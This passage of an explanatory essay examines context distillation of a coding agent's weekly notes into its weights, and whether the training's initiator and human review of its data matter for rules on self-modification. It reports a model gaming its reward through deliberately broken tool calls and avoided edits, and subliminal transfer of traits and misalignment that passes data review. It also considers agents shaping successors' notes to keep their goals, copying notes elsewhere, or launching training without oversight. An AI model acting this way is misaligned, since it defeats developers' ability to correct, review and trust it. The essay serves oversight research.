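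The argument seems to cover a whole year of weekly runs as well. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, describe an ideal series in which each new model exactly matches the previous model reading the latest notes. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_i$ the model after round $i$, and $c_i$ the notes for that round. Then for every task $q$ and answer $y$,

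$$\pi_i(y\mid q)=\pi_{i-1}(y\mid q,c_i)$$

A task with notes in front of it is just a longer task, so the same equation applies to the right-hand side, which becomes $\pi_{i-2}(y\mid q,c_{i-1},c_i)$. Continuing back to the original model gives

$$\pi_i(y\mid q)=\pi_0(y\mid q,c_1,c_2,\ldots,c_i)$$

After 52 perfect rounds, the agent would behave just as the original model would with a year of notes in front of it.

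The argument that distilling notes is equivalent to reading them can also support restricting the notes. If an AI lab's agent builds better successors after distilling its notes, it can already do so when it reads them, so a ban on distillation alone would leave that ability in place. A legislator could treat the two equally by restricting both.

The derivation depends on the words "every task" because its second step assumes that the first distilled model matches its teacher even on tasks that come with the second week's notes. The first week's practice tasks did not include those notes, so nothing in the training ensures this. At 15,000 tokens a week, a year of notes comes to 780,000 tokens, almost four times as much text as Composer 2.5 accepts. A company with a model like that could not run the original model with all the notes, and so could not test that version in place of the distilled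 one. Zheng and colleagues present the equation as a criticism of repeated distillation. They argue that even a perfect series of distillations would inherit the original model's difficulty with very long texts and would absorb useless notes along with useful ones.

### How much of the notes' effect survives

Gou and colleagues measured the loss on 749 software tasks. In each task, an agent gets a code repository and a description of a problem, and can edit files and run tests. It makes several attempts, with its earlier ones in view. The record of these attempts, typically over 80,000 tokens long, serves as the notes. A teacher with a condensed version of the whole record then goes back through the attempts and writes what it would now do at each turn. The student learns to make those decisions when it can see only what had happened up to that turn. The method doesn't require carrying out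 the new decisions in the repository. The researchers also tested it on six text-adventure games.

| Method | Software tasks solved | Share of gain kept | Game score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 5.3% | 0% | 18.5 | 0% |
| Record in context | 76.4% | 100% | 45.6 | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 3.8% | 17.8 | −2.6% |
| Distillation | 51.4% | 64.8% | 43.8 | 93.4% |

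A method's share of the gain is its improvement divided by the improvement from reading the record. For distillation on the software tasks, this is (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3), or 64.8%. Plain fine-tuning on the same experience achieves almost nothing, probably because it teaches the agent to repeat what it did instead of doing what it would do with hindsight.

Distillation works far better, but the distilled agent still solves 25 fewer tasks per hundred than the agent with its record. The agent had already attempted these tasks, so reading the record comes close to looking up the answer. Some of the gap may come from too little training. When the researchers raised the number of teacher-written sequences from one to 16 per attempt, the share of the gain rose from 31.8% to 64.8%.

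On two of the games, Gou and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, the method used in the coding agent's weekly run. It kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% when the teacher wrote the practice answers. They suspect that a student without the record hardly ever makes the good moves, so the teacher gets no chance to reinforce them. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* reports the same weakness on problems where the student fails at every attempt. The coding agent already gave "make" a probability of 0.2, so it would learn that lesson. But a ten-step release procedure that it would never produce on its own might not transfer at all, even if the agent follows it correctly from the notes.

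The least favourable result for distillation comes from *Externalise the Memory*, in which a model steers a simulated robot arm towards a cube and can look up lessons and pictures from its own past attempts. Student models trained on this model's behaviour, including the gist of the lessons it had looked up, reached the cube in 26 of 100 trials, compared with 25 for students trained only on its actions. When one of the distilled students got the lessons back in its context, with no change to its weights, its successes rose from 15 to 49.

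The one-point difference is weak evidence. With 100 trials per group, a difference had to be about 14 points to count as significant, so the paper withdraws the claim that memory went into the weights without declaring it false. The comparison group had also learned from actions that the lessons had already improved, so the teacher is a fairer benchmark. It succeeded in 22% of trials without its memory and 49% with it. By that measure, the distilled students still gained very little.

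Without memory, the model tended to aim too far to one side. The students all learned roughly the teacher's average correction and applied it wherever the arm started. With the lessons in context, the correction varied between trials according to what each starting position required. The paper's exploratory explanation is that distillation transfers the average correction but not the part that depends on the situation.

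If the same were true of coding agents, it could matter for safety. A note might allow the agent to delete files freely in the scratch folder but require it to ask first in the production folder. An agent that had learned only the average of those two rules would ask too often in the scratch folder and too seldom in the production folder.

Distillation can also improve performance more than the notes do. *Cortex* reports that on text-based household tasks, one model gained about 30% more from distillation than from reading the notes. On customer-service tasks, a different model succeeded 60.3% of the time without notes, 64.7% with them and 56.3% after distillation. Those differences are small for a test with 100 cases, but they don't support the idea that the distilled agent is the same agent with its notes stored elsewhere.

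### What else the training changes

A notes file affects the agent only when a program puts it into the context, whereas a change to the weights is present in every task, including those unrelated to the notes. Gou and colleagues tested their distilled model on 494 software tasks that were not used in its training. It solved 8.84% of them on the first try, compared with 4.62% before distillation, and the improvement was just as large in unfamiliar repositories. The agent would have had no notes to load for those tasks. This side effect was welcome, but training can also damage skills that no one meant to change, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

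In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) measured the damage while teaching models 5,000 invented news stories. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), cuts each story at several points. The teacher gets the text before each cut as context, and the student learns to predict the next sentence without that text. The table gives percentage scores for one seven-billion-parameter model.

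| Version of the model | Questions on the stories | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate best for the stories | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning, gentler learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, gentler learning rate | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

Plain fine-tuning at full strength halves the model's mathematics score, and DiSC avoids most of that loss. But for the last two rows, the researchers picked the learning rate at which the model learned the most while losing no more than about five points on each of the other skills. Under that limit, plain fine-tuning preserves those skills about as well as DiSC, but the model learns more about the stories with DiSC.

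Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning did the most harm to skills gained in post-training, such as following instructions. In three of their four models, the correlation between what post-training had added and what fine-tuning then removed was between 0.83 and 0.98. An agent's habit of asking before it deletes files also comes largely from post-training, so it may be one of the agent's more fragile behaviors, though none of the study's seven benchmarks measures this kind of caution.

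On-policy training may limit the harm. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one model on science questions, software tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The teacher was the same model with a worked example in its context. The model kept each skill as it learned the next, whereas with plain fine-tuning it began to lose a skill as soon as training moved on. In a separate test on natural disasters from 2025, distillation reached 89% accuracy and plain fine-tuning 80%. A model with the right article in its context scored 91%, so storing plain facts in the weights can work almost as well as keeping them in context. The researchers acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains.

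Their student models sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. The teacher had a text in its context, and the students copied its phrasing. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly fixed this. The fault is small, but it means that a perfect match with the teacher isn't quite what a developer wants.

Some theory supports the better retention. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that a student can keep learning by self-distillation and still reach its earlier correct answers. In the same model, plain fine-tuning drives the probability of old solutions towards zero where they conflict with new ones. Real training does not always meet the theorem's conditions, and *iSDFT* (2026) cites recent work in which self-distillation damaged reasoning or earlier abilities.

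A company that tests only on its own codebase could miss serious damage to the model's other abilities, as a result in *Cortex* shows. The researchers distilled the same household-task notes into one model in two ways, by adjusting existing connections and by adding new ones. On those tasks, both versions recovered roughly the full benefit of the notes. On general knowledge and mathematics, however, one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other kept 23%.

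### After many rounds

Repeated distillation departs furthest from the ideal equation when nothing protects the earlier lessons. Zheng and colleagues distilled several hundred short documents, one after another, into a single adapter for a model with seven billion parameters. On questions about stories, the model then scored 4.1 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 15.0 for the original model. Its accuracy on everyday general knowledge fell from 85% to 19%, about what guessing would achieve. These results come from baselines that the researchers hoped to beat. A separate adapter for each document, with a program to choose among them, scored 28.5 on the stories, and retrieving the text of three documents scored 47.4.

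Other researchers have done far better with a single, growing memory. In *Cortex*, a 14-billion-parameter model learned 50 facts in 50 separate updates, after which it kept 88.9% of the benefit of having the facts in context and 99.8% of its other abilities. Each new update also trained the model on questions about earlier facts. Without those questions, accuracy on a fact 25 updates later fell from over 96% to 40.5% with one way of storing the update and to 8.0% with the other. The weights from earlier updates stayed frozen, but later changes interfered with how the model used them.

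The fifty facts total about 800 tokens, roughly a twentieth of what the coding agent writes in a week. The better version of the model could state 95% of the new facts but drew a further conclusion from them only 49% of the time. It is hard to say how far this result applies to a year of notes about a codebase.

For agents, the most worrying evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*. Their models answer questions by searching the web, extract lessons from the results, distil those lessons into their weights and repeat the process. With on-policy distillation, performance rose in the first round and then fell, in some set-ups below its starting level. After three rounds, one model answered 64% of questions without searching. Its teacher had read all the lessons at once, including those about when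 to stop, and seems to have taught it to finish too early. This failure disappeared when a program gave the teacher only the lessons relevant to each step.

The declining models also became worse at using notes. The equation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every model in the series uses notes as well as the first one did. This decline is especially damaging in a loop, since each week's model is the next week's teacher.

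Chen and colleagues got stable gains by distilling general principles instead of details, choosing lessons step by step, and having the student learn from complete, successful attempts written by the teacher. The last method seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who found on-policy training better. The tasks probably explain the difference. A web search can take up to a hundred steps, and if the student goes wrong early, the teacher can offer little useful guidance on the rest of the attempt. The coding agent's real tasks are also long, although its practice answers are only 1,000 tokens each.

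The agent's notes are a worse fit for the recipe, because a test command is the kind of detail that did not last well. But the command comes up every day in one codebase, while a web address from one search may never be useful again. Repeated distillation can work under favourable conditions. In Gou and colleagues' experiments with text games, five rounds of playing and distilling raised the average score from 7.1 to 47.0, even though each round discarded the previous record.

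### Reading, deleting and copying

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, argues that agents should do most of their learning in text. People can read a notes file, correct it, compare it with last week's and restore an old copy. They can also give it to a different model, but lessons in the weights don't carry over when the model is replaced. Letta accepts distillation and expects developers to eventually distil text memories into weights for efficiency, but it sees the text as what lasts.

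Letta says that modern models are too large to store a copy for every update, which is true for a provider with a separate model for each of a million users, but not for one software company. At two bytes each, 50 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, so a year of weekly copies would need about five terabytes. Small adapters would need very little storage.

A more serious difference is that notes are easier to inspect than weights. An engineer could read the coding agent's new notes for the week, about 11,000 words, in under an hour. No one can read the resulting change to the weights, and tests find only the changes that someone thought to test for. Distillation is easier to inspect than most training because it starts from readable text. If the company keeps the file, it knows what the lessons were about, but not which of them the model learned or what else it learned from the practice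 answers.

The clearest advantage of text is that a single item is easier to delete. Suppose that in week five the agent notes a customer's name from a bug report, and the customer later asks the company to remove it. Someone can delete the line from the notes file and search for later notes that repeat it. Because the weights have no such line, the company could instead go back to the week-four model and repeat the later training runs without the name. But a model that had learned the name wrote the later notes used in those runs, so they may still reflect it.

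It could instead train the model not to mention the customer. *Cortex* tests this kind of suppression by distilling an instruction to refuse questions about a chosen person or thing. The models mostly learned to refuse, but their scores on related questions they should still have answered fell by roughly 9 to 20 points out of 100. The paper also points out that a refusal does not prove the information is gone.

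The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* focuses more on how far an agent can drift from the version its developer tested. An agent with text memory always runs on the tested weights and can read only so much at once. If it starts to behave oddly, people can remove the notes. Repeated training has no such limit, and small weekly changes can add up to a large one by the end of the year. The essay treats the difference as a matter of degree, since a developer could also limit changes to the weights.

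A natural limit would be a maximum distance from the tested model. Distillation does well by this measure. In one experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher with its example in context was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model after plain fine-tuning was 1.26 nats away. But distance may be a poor guide to harm. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that larger distances went with more forgetting on their news stories, but often with less forgetting on medical texts. Each comparison had only six results, so the pattern is tentative, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on distance.

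Text memory has its own dangers. An agent that reasons its way to a new goal can save that goal in a file as easily as in its weights, and the next session will start from it. Months of notes are also hard to reproduce in a test before release. If several agents share a file, a bad lesson in it reaches all of them.

Training a lesson into shared weights can spread it further, because everyone who uses the model gets the update. Letta warns that training one model on many users' experience could leak one customer's private data to another. This risk comes from the sharing, so a provider that pools its customers' notes in one searchable file creates it even without training. A software company that trains a private copy of the model on its own notes doesn't expose anyone else's data.

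The best reply to the case for text is that an agent can copy text much more easily than weights. The coding agent's notes file is about one megabyte. An agent with internet access could paste it into another account and start a second agent with the same lessons and habits, perhaps on another company's model. To copy distilled lessons, it would have to steal the weights, or at least an adapter, and have access to a matching base model. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that text may be more dangerous in this respect, although it treats opaque memories shared by many agents as a greater concern. Distillation removes the danger of copied notes only if the company deletes the notes afterwards, which means losing the readable record.

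### Which differences justify a separate rule

Imperfect copying does not by itself justify a separate rule for weights. An agent that loses a third of its lessons is usually less useful but no more dangerous. Leaks between customers don't justify a separate rule either, because a rule about which customers' data may influence an agent would cover both files and weights. A rule against agents acquiring new goals would also have to cover both.

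The argument for a separate rule is that training can have side effects that are hard to undo. A company can read a line it has added to the notes file and delete it, but training on that line may weaken an unrelated skill, and the company cannot remove the line's effect without going back to older weights. This justifies tests after a training run that an edit to a text file would not need. The tests should cover more than the codebase, and they should compare the new model with the original as well as with last week's, because a series of small losses could otherwise go unnoticed.

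None of this justifies forbidding an agent to hold in its weights what it is allowed to keep in its notes. The side effects are a problem of quality and control, and they would be the same if a person had written every note. An agent can also learn how to build better AI systems from a text file, so a rule that covers only the weights would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

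## Does it matter who starts the training?

Several of the proposed bans depend on whether people take part in changing an AI system, not on where the system keeps what it has learned. The software company can divide the work of its weekly run in very different ways without altering the training itself.

### Four arrangements

An engineer might order a single training run when the notes file gets too long, or schedule a script to repeat the run every Sunday night without anyone deciding again. The agent might ask for a run and wait for a person to agree, or it might have permission to choose the data, launch the job and switch to the new weights without asking anyone.

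*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers partly by who checks the result, which helps in judging how autonomous each arrangement is. In its terms, a human is in the loop when a person reviews every change, and on the loop when an automatic signal judges the changes but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers describe a human on the loop.

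| Act | Engineer's order | Schedule | Agent's request | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the notes | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Selecting notes and practice tasks | Engineer | Script | Agent | Agent |
| Producing the teacher's targets | Frozen copy of the model | Frozen copy of the model | Frozen copy of the model | Frozen copy of the model |
| Starting the run | Engineer | Script | Agent, once a person agrees | Agent |
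| Approving the result | Engineer | Script, with tests that people chose | Person | Agent |
| Deploying it | Engineer | Script | Person | Agent |
| "Self-modification" in ordinary language? | No | Loosely | Partly | Yes |
| Autonomy test | Human in the loop | Closed, unless people check the results | Human in the loop | Closed |

Most people would say that the company retrained its agent if an engineer ordered and ran the training, and that the agent modified itself if it did both alone. It is harder to name the cases where the agent runs training that someone else ordered, or requests training that someone else runs. People say that a phone updates itself overnight, but they don't think the phone decided to. A patient who asks for surgery has chosen the change but has not operated on themselves.

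The autonomy test gives less intuitive answers, because permission to start training matters less than a check at the end. If a script deploys any weights that pass its tests, the loop is closed, even though people designed the whole process and the agent only wrote notes. If an agent picks its own training data and asks for a run, a human is in the loop as long as someone reviews the new weights. But if the person only approves the start of the run and the weights are then deployed automatically, the loop is closed.

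### What the "self" includes

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and suggests that where we draw a system's boundaries affects how well we understand what it can do. Whether the coding agent modifies itself depends largely on that boundary. The weights alone cannot modify anything. If the system consists of the model, its notes and the script, the scheduled run is self-modification. If it also includes the engineers, every way of starting the training counts as self-modification, but so does any other software update the company makes.

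As a working rule, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts a study as self-improvement if what changes includes the system running the loop, whether that is its weights, its memory or the software around the model. An agent that launches its own training therefore qualifies. When an engineer runs the whole process, the agent's weights look more like a separate target. But because the rule also covers memory, an agent that keeps improving its own notes file would qualify without any training.

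Salvaggio also argues that a loop with no outside input degrades, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The coding agent gets plenty of outside input from failed tests, bug reports and reviewers' objections. This input should help the agent keep learning useful things, and it weakens the claim that the agent is improving itself without help.

### The case for a human decision

Drexler (2019) makes a well-developed case for keeping the agent out of its own training in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A person who does a job also learns from it, but AI developers can separate learning from acting. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to include the tools for building translation systems. Developers can collect experience from many copies of a system, use it to train a new version in one place, test that version and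 release it as a fixed piece of software.

Drexler allows that "self modification" may be a natural name when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat that process as internal to the system. When an engineer orders the training, the replacement isn't automatic, so the first condition fails. Training run by a scheduled script meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on whether the script counts as part of the agent. An agent that carries out the whole process alone meets both conditions.

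The separation matters because it gives someone time to test the update or refuse it between learning a lesson and acting on it. Requiring a human decision to start also means that no update happens if nobody acts. If the responsible engineer goes on holiday for three weeks, a company that relies on the engineer's order gets no updates, and an agent that has to ask waits for an answer. Under the schedule, three new models go into use in that time, and an agent acting alone could produce any number.

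This is a good reason to care who starts the run, but Drexler's account of oversight doesn't require a person to start every one. Drexler distinguishes participation, which means working inside the development process and perhaps slowing it down, from guidance and monitoring, which people can do from outside that process. They guide it by setting its objectives and assessing its results. They monitor it by watching its data, its resources and the abilities of what it produces, so that they can intervene. A scheduled run that people monitor closely may therefore be safer than one that an engineer orders without looking at the result.

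Drexler's claim that oversight need not cause delay is mainly about basic research, such as work on better algorithms, whose products do not act directly on the world. An agent that edits a company's code acts on the world directly, and Drexler expects extensive human involvement in many applications of this kind.

The same report also shows the limits of a rule about self-modification. In Drexler's account, AI research can speed itself up through many separate tools and teams, without any single system improving itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that people, AI agents and automated tests can bring about recursive improvement together, and it asks for specifics on how much humans are involved and where. Banning agents from starting their own training would leave this kind of acceleration legal, even though it is what many of the drafters fear.

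### The agent as author

Who starts the training is arguably not decisive, because the agent has already written the notes that contain much of what its successor will learn.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT experiment that shows how much it can matter who writes the training text. The researchers trained a model to write its own training data, using a method called SEAL that has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. A program fine-tunes an adapter on this list, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the researchers train the model to write more lists like the ones that raised its score the most. SEAL uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of matching a teacher's probabilities, but like the weekly run, it updates a model's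 weights using text that a model wrote.

The table gives the percentage of questions a seven-billion-parameter model answered correctly. In one test, the program updated the model on one passage at a time, and in the other it updated the model on 200 passages at once.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
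| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's implications, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's score. Training on the passage along with text that the model had learned to write for itself raised the score by 14 points. The model's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is too small on single passages to mean much, but it is 4.4 points on the larger set. Learning to write the text took only two rounds of practice, with 50 passages in each.

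In another experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model also chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the ways of varying the examples. After practice, 29 of its 40 update instructions (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with eight of 40 (20%) before. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because a good update could solve them. Human-designed settings solved all eight.

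A fixed program ran every SEAL update, and the researchers chose the passages, the questions and the reward, so the model had much less freedom than these results might suggest. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model's instructions for changing itself could in principle be any code, whereas SEAL limits them to data and settings. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it was trained on new ones. Even so, Zweiger and colleagues use the phrase "structured self-modification" to describe a future agent that would write such an update after an interaction. Their use of the term depends on the model writing the update, even if a fixed program carries it out.

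The coding agent has less influence than SEAL, because nobody rewards it for writing notes that change its successor. Its influence can still build up over several weeks. If it notes that test commands are worth recording in full, next week's model may take fuller notes, and the model after that will learn from them.

More worrying lessons could spread in the same way. Developers normally choose post-training data with care, but an agent's experience at work comes from whatever job it has. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people in sales, who often become better at manipulating others. The essay also discusses Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread between versions of an AI, because it gives the AI a reason to shape later versions. An agent with that desire would not need to start its own training,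 because it could write suitable notes for the scheduled weekly training to distill into its weights.

### Updates every five hours

Cursor already updates a commercial coding model far more often than once a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a process that can deliver new weights every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs tests before deployment. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

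This is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and not context distillation. Cursor runs the process, and the model does not control when it happens. Few people would call it self-modification, but the model's behaviour twice distorted its own training. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have made fewer and fewer edits.

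The company's control over the start of training did not prevent either problem, but engineers noticed both and changed the rewards. This is a good example of Drexler's guidance and monitoring from outside the loop. The coding agent influences its training more directly than Cursor's model does, because it writes the lessons itself and its own probabilities serve as the targets. Cursor's rewards depend on how users respond.

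At this speed, a person could hardly give each update much thought. Jackson and colleagues write that they deploy a new version if the test results are good, but they don't say whether anyone approves each one. If a person had to approve all 34 and spent an hour on each, it would take most of a working week, including some nights.

### When approval becomes a formality

A person can also start and approve every run without really controlling it if AI has done most of the work leading up to the decision. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code count too. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they're merged. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people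 can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Research is moving in the same direction. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

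An engineer at such a company might launch a distillation run with a script that an AI wrote, review results from tests that an AI designed, and read a summary by the agent seeking the update. The engineer would have started the training and approved the result, as some of the proposed rules require, but almost everything they knew about the update would have come from an AI.

The share of code is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures who writes the lines, while people at Anthropic still set the goals and direct the work. An engineer can also block an update without understanding it. Requiring that engineer's approval is useful once something has visibly gone wrong, but it protects much less against faults that nobody has noticed. Someone who has approved 50 good updates in a row may also not look closely at the next.

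### Whether an agent would want to start

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI with its own goals would often have good reason not to retrain itself, because its successor might have different goals and be better at pursuing them. The AI would face much the same danger from its successor as people face from advanced AI. This argument challenges the assumption, made by people who fear agents that retrain themselves, that the agents would choose to do so.

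Reusing the original training objective for the successor would not remove the danger, because models can learn goals that differ from the ones their training rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. A retrained AI could likewise pick up a new goal, which the earlier version might regard as a disaster.

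Salib expects AI systems to recognise this risk before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can reliably control a successor's goals. Systems at about human level would then prefer to wait. Salib acknowledges that the argument does not apply to a tool with no awareness of its own goals, and that people may keep building more capable systems whatever the existing ones prefer.

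Such an agent would also have less reason to fear context distillation than any other kind of training, because distillation aims to make it behave as it already does with its notes. It would still have some reason to be cautious about the side effects of repeated training, but less than if it were trained on a stranger's data. An agent that expected people to retrain it anyway might have a reason to write notes that protected its present goals. If Salib is right, there could be more reason to distrust the notes when people start the run than when the agent is free to refuse.

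### What the initiator changes

If all four arrangements used the same notes, practice tasks and settings, they would produce the same weights, apart from small random differences, because the training objective doesn't depend on who launched the job. A bad lesson would enter the model in all four cases. What the model learns would change only if whoever starts the run also selects different material.

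Who starts the training does affect how often it can happen. The less demanding form of the run takes about ten minutes on 16 chips, so an agent with constant access to them could in theory retrain itself over 130 times a day. A single coding agent would gain little from this, because it would write only about 16 new tokens of notes between runs. But a provider that collected notes from thousands of agents would have enough new material for very frequent updates, and waiting for a person to start each one could slow the process a great deal.

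The training also becomes harder to stop as the agent does more of the process. If a scheduled script starts the training, anyone with access to the schedule can switch it off, and the script will not restart by itself. An agent that can launch training jobs might find another way to run one if it treats the update as part of its task. To prevent this reliably, the company would have to revoke the agent's access to the cluster, which the agent may also need for its ordinary work.

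Finally, who starts the training affects who is accountable for a bad update. If an engineer ordered the run, that engineer can explain why. If the run was scheduled, the person who wrote the script may have left the company, and nobody may have felt responsible for the update that did the damage. If the agent asked for the run, a person agreed to it, though perhaps relying on the agent's own account. If the agent acted alone, the last human decision may have been to give it access to the cluster months earlier, for a different purpose.

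## Can people review the training data well enough?

An engineer who approves the weekly run also approves the data it uses. The usefulness of that approval depends on how much of the data the engineer can read, and on whether the engineer can tell from reading it what the model will learn.

### How much there is to read

A reviewer could look at the notes, the practice answers or the teacher's probabilities for each token. The table shows how long the text would take to read at an assumed 240 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose but is probably too fast for checking code.

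| Text | Words | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| One week's new notes | 11,000 | about 45 minutes |
| The whole notes file | 150,000 | about 10 hours |
| A 1% sample of the practice answers | 150,000 | about 10 hours |
| All the practice answers | 15 million | about 1,040 hours |

One person can keep up with the notes, but reading all of each week's practice answers would take 26 people working full-time.

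The company might check a random 1% of the answers instead, which is 200 out of 20,000. If $k$ of the answers are bad, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about $0.99^k$. With 20 bad answers, the reviewer would miss all of them 82% of the time. Nearly 300 answers would have to be bad for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and this assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad answer on sight. For faults someone has thought of in advance, such as commands that delete files, a program could do much better by searching every answer.

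No person could read all the probabilities. If the training keeps 256 of them at each position, as Ye and colleagues did, the run uses about five billion. Reading them at one per second would take 160 years.

But much of what the student learns comes from those numbers. The student writes the practice answers itself, so they mainly show how it already behaves. Early in the run, about four in five answers that run the tests would start with some command other than "make". A reviewer would see mostly wrong commands, even though the training was teaching the right one. Throwing out the wrong answers would remove much of what the student learns from.

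A program can at least show reviewers where to look, because the training already computes how far apart teacher and student are at every token. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much the likelihood of each token in a set of answers changed when a model's prompt favoured either owls or malicious replies instead of being neutral. On average, five tokens per answer accounted for 67% of the total change for owls and 71% for malicious replies.

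If the weekly run were equally concentrated, a reviewer could check the five most affected tokens in each answer. Checking all 100,000 of these tokens would take about 140 hours at five seconds each. Some would be as easy to understand as "make", but others might be a choice between two ordinary words, with no visible reason why the notes made one more likely.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction,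 and afterwards it is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though a reviewer would find nothing to object to in a list such as "412, 533, 654".

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, a training step towards the teacher's outputs then also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects, even if the outputs are about something else. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Context distillation normally meets the requirement of shared starting weights, because teacher and student are two copies of one model. The cat experiment is close to off-policy context distillation, since the main difference between the two models is a text that is only in the teacher's context.

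Later work found that the teacher and student do not need to share a starting point, although sharing one makes a large difference when the student learns from sampled numbers. Tang and colleagues trained small open models called Pythia on number lists in thousands of runs. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of students exceeded every control student, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

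The weekly run uses the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than sampled text. Tang and colleagues also tested this kind of training. Their students wrote their own continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher only supplied probabilities. The preference passed between models with different starting weights, and pairs from the same model did not consistently show stronger transfer. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. The hidden signal could therefore remain even if the company cut its practice set to a size that one person can read in two days.

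When only the teacher's text is available, quantity seems to matter more. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) measured how clearly a teacher's hidden trait shows up after training. The score rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 6.7 with 20,000 and 8.5 with 60,000. The researchers then excluded from training the first token in each example where the teacher departed from the original model. The scores fell to 1.1, 4.8 and 7.1, so the trait was also present elsewhere in the text.

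Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to be a dependable channel. In their experiments it occurred only with adapters of a suitable size and vanished when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model named the wolf 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt. The original model named it 9% of the time.

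Tang and colleagues have since found the effect when training changes all the weights, so that part of the objection does not hold generally. The effect's dependence on the prompt is less reassuring for the coding agent than for a chatbot, because the agent would probably work under the same standing instructions as in its practice tasks.

### From odd preferences to harmful behaviour

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behaviour can spread in the same way as a preference for owls. They trained a teacher model to give bad answers about medicine or sport, then used it to train a student, a copy of the original model, on harmless requests. In the on-policy version, the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student chose.

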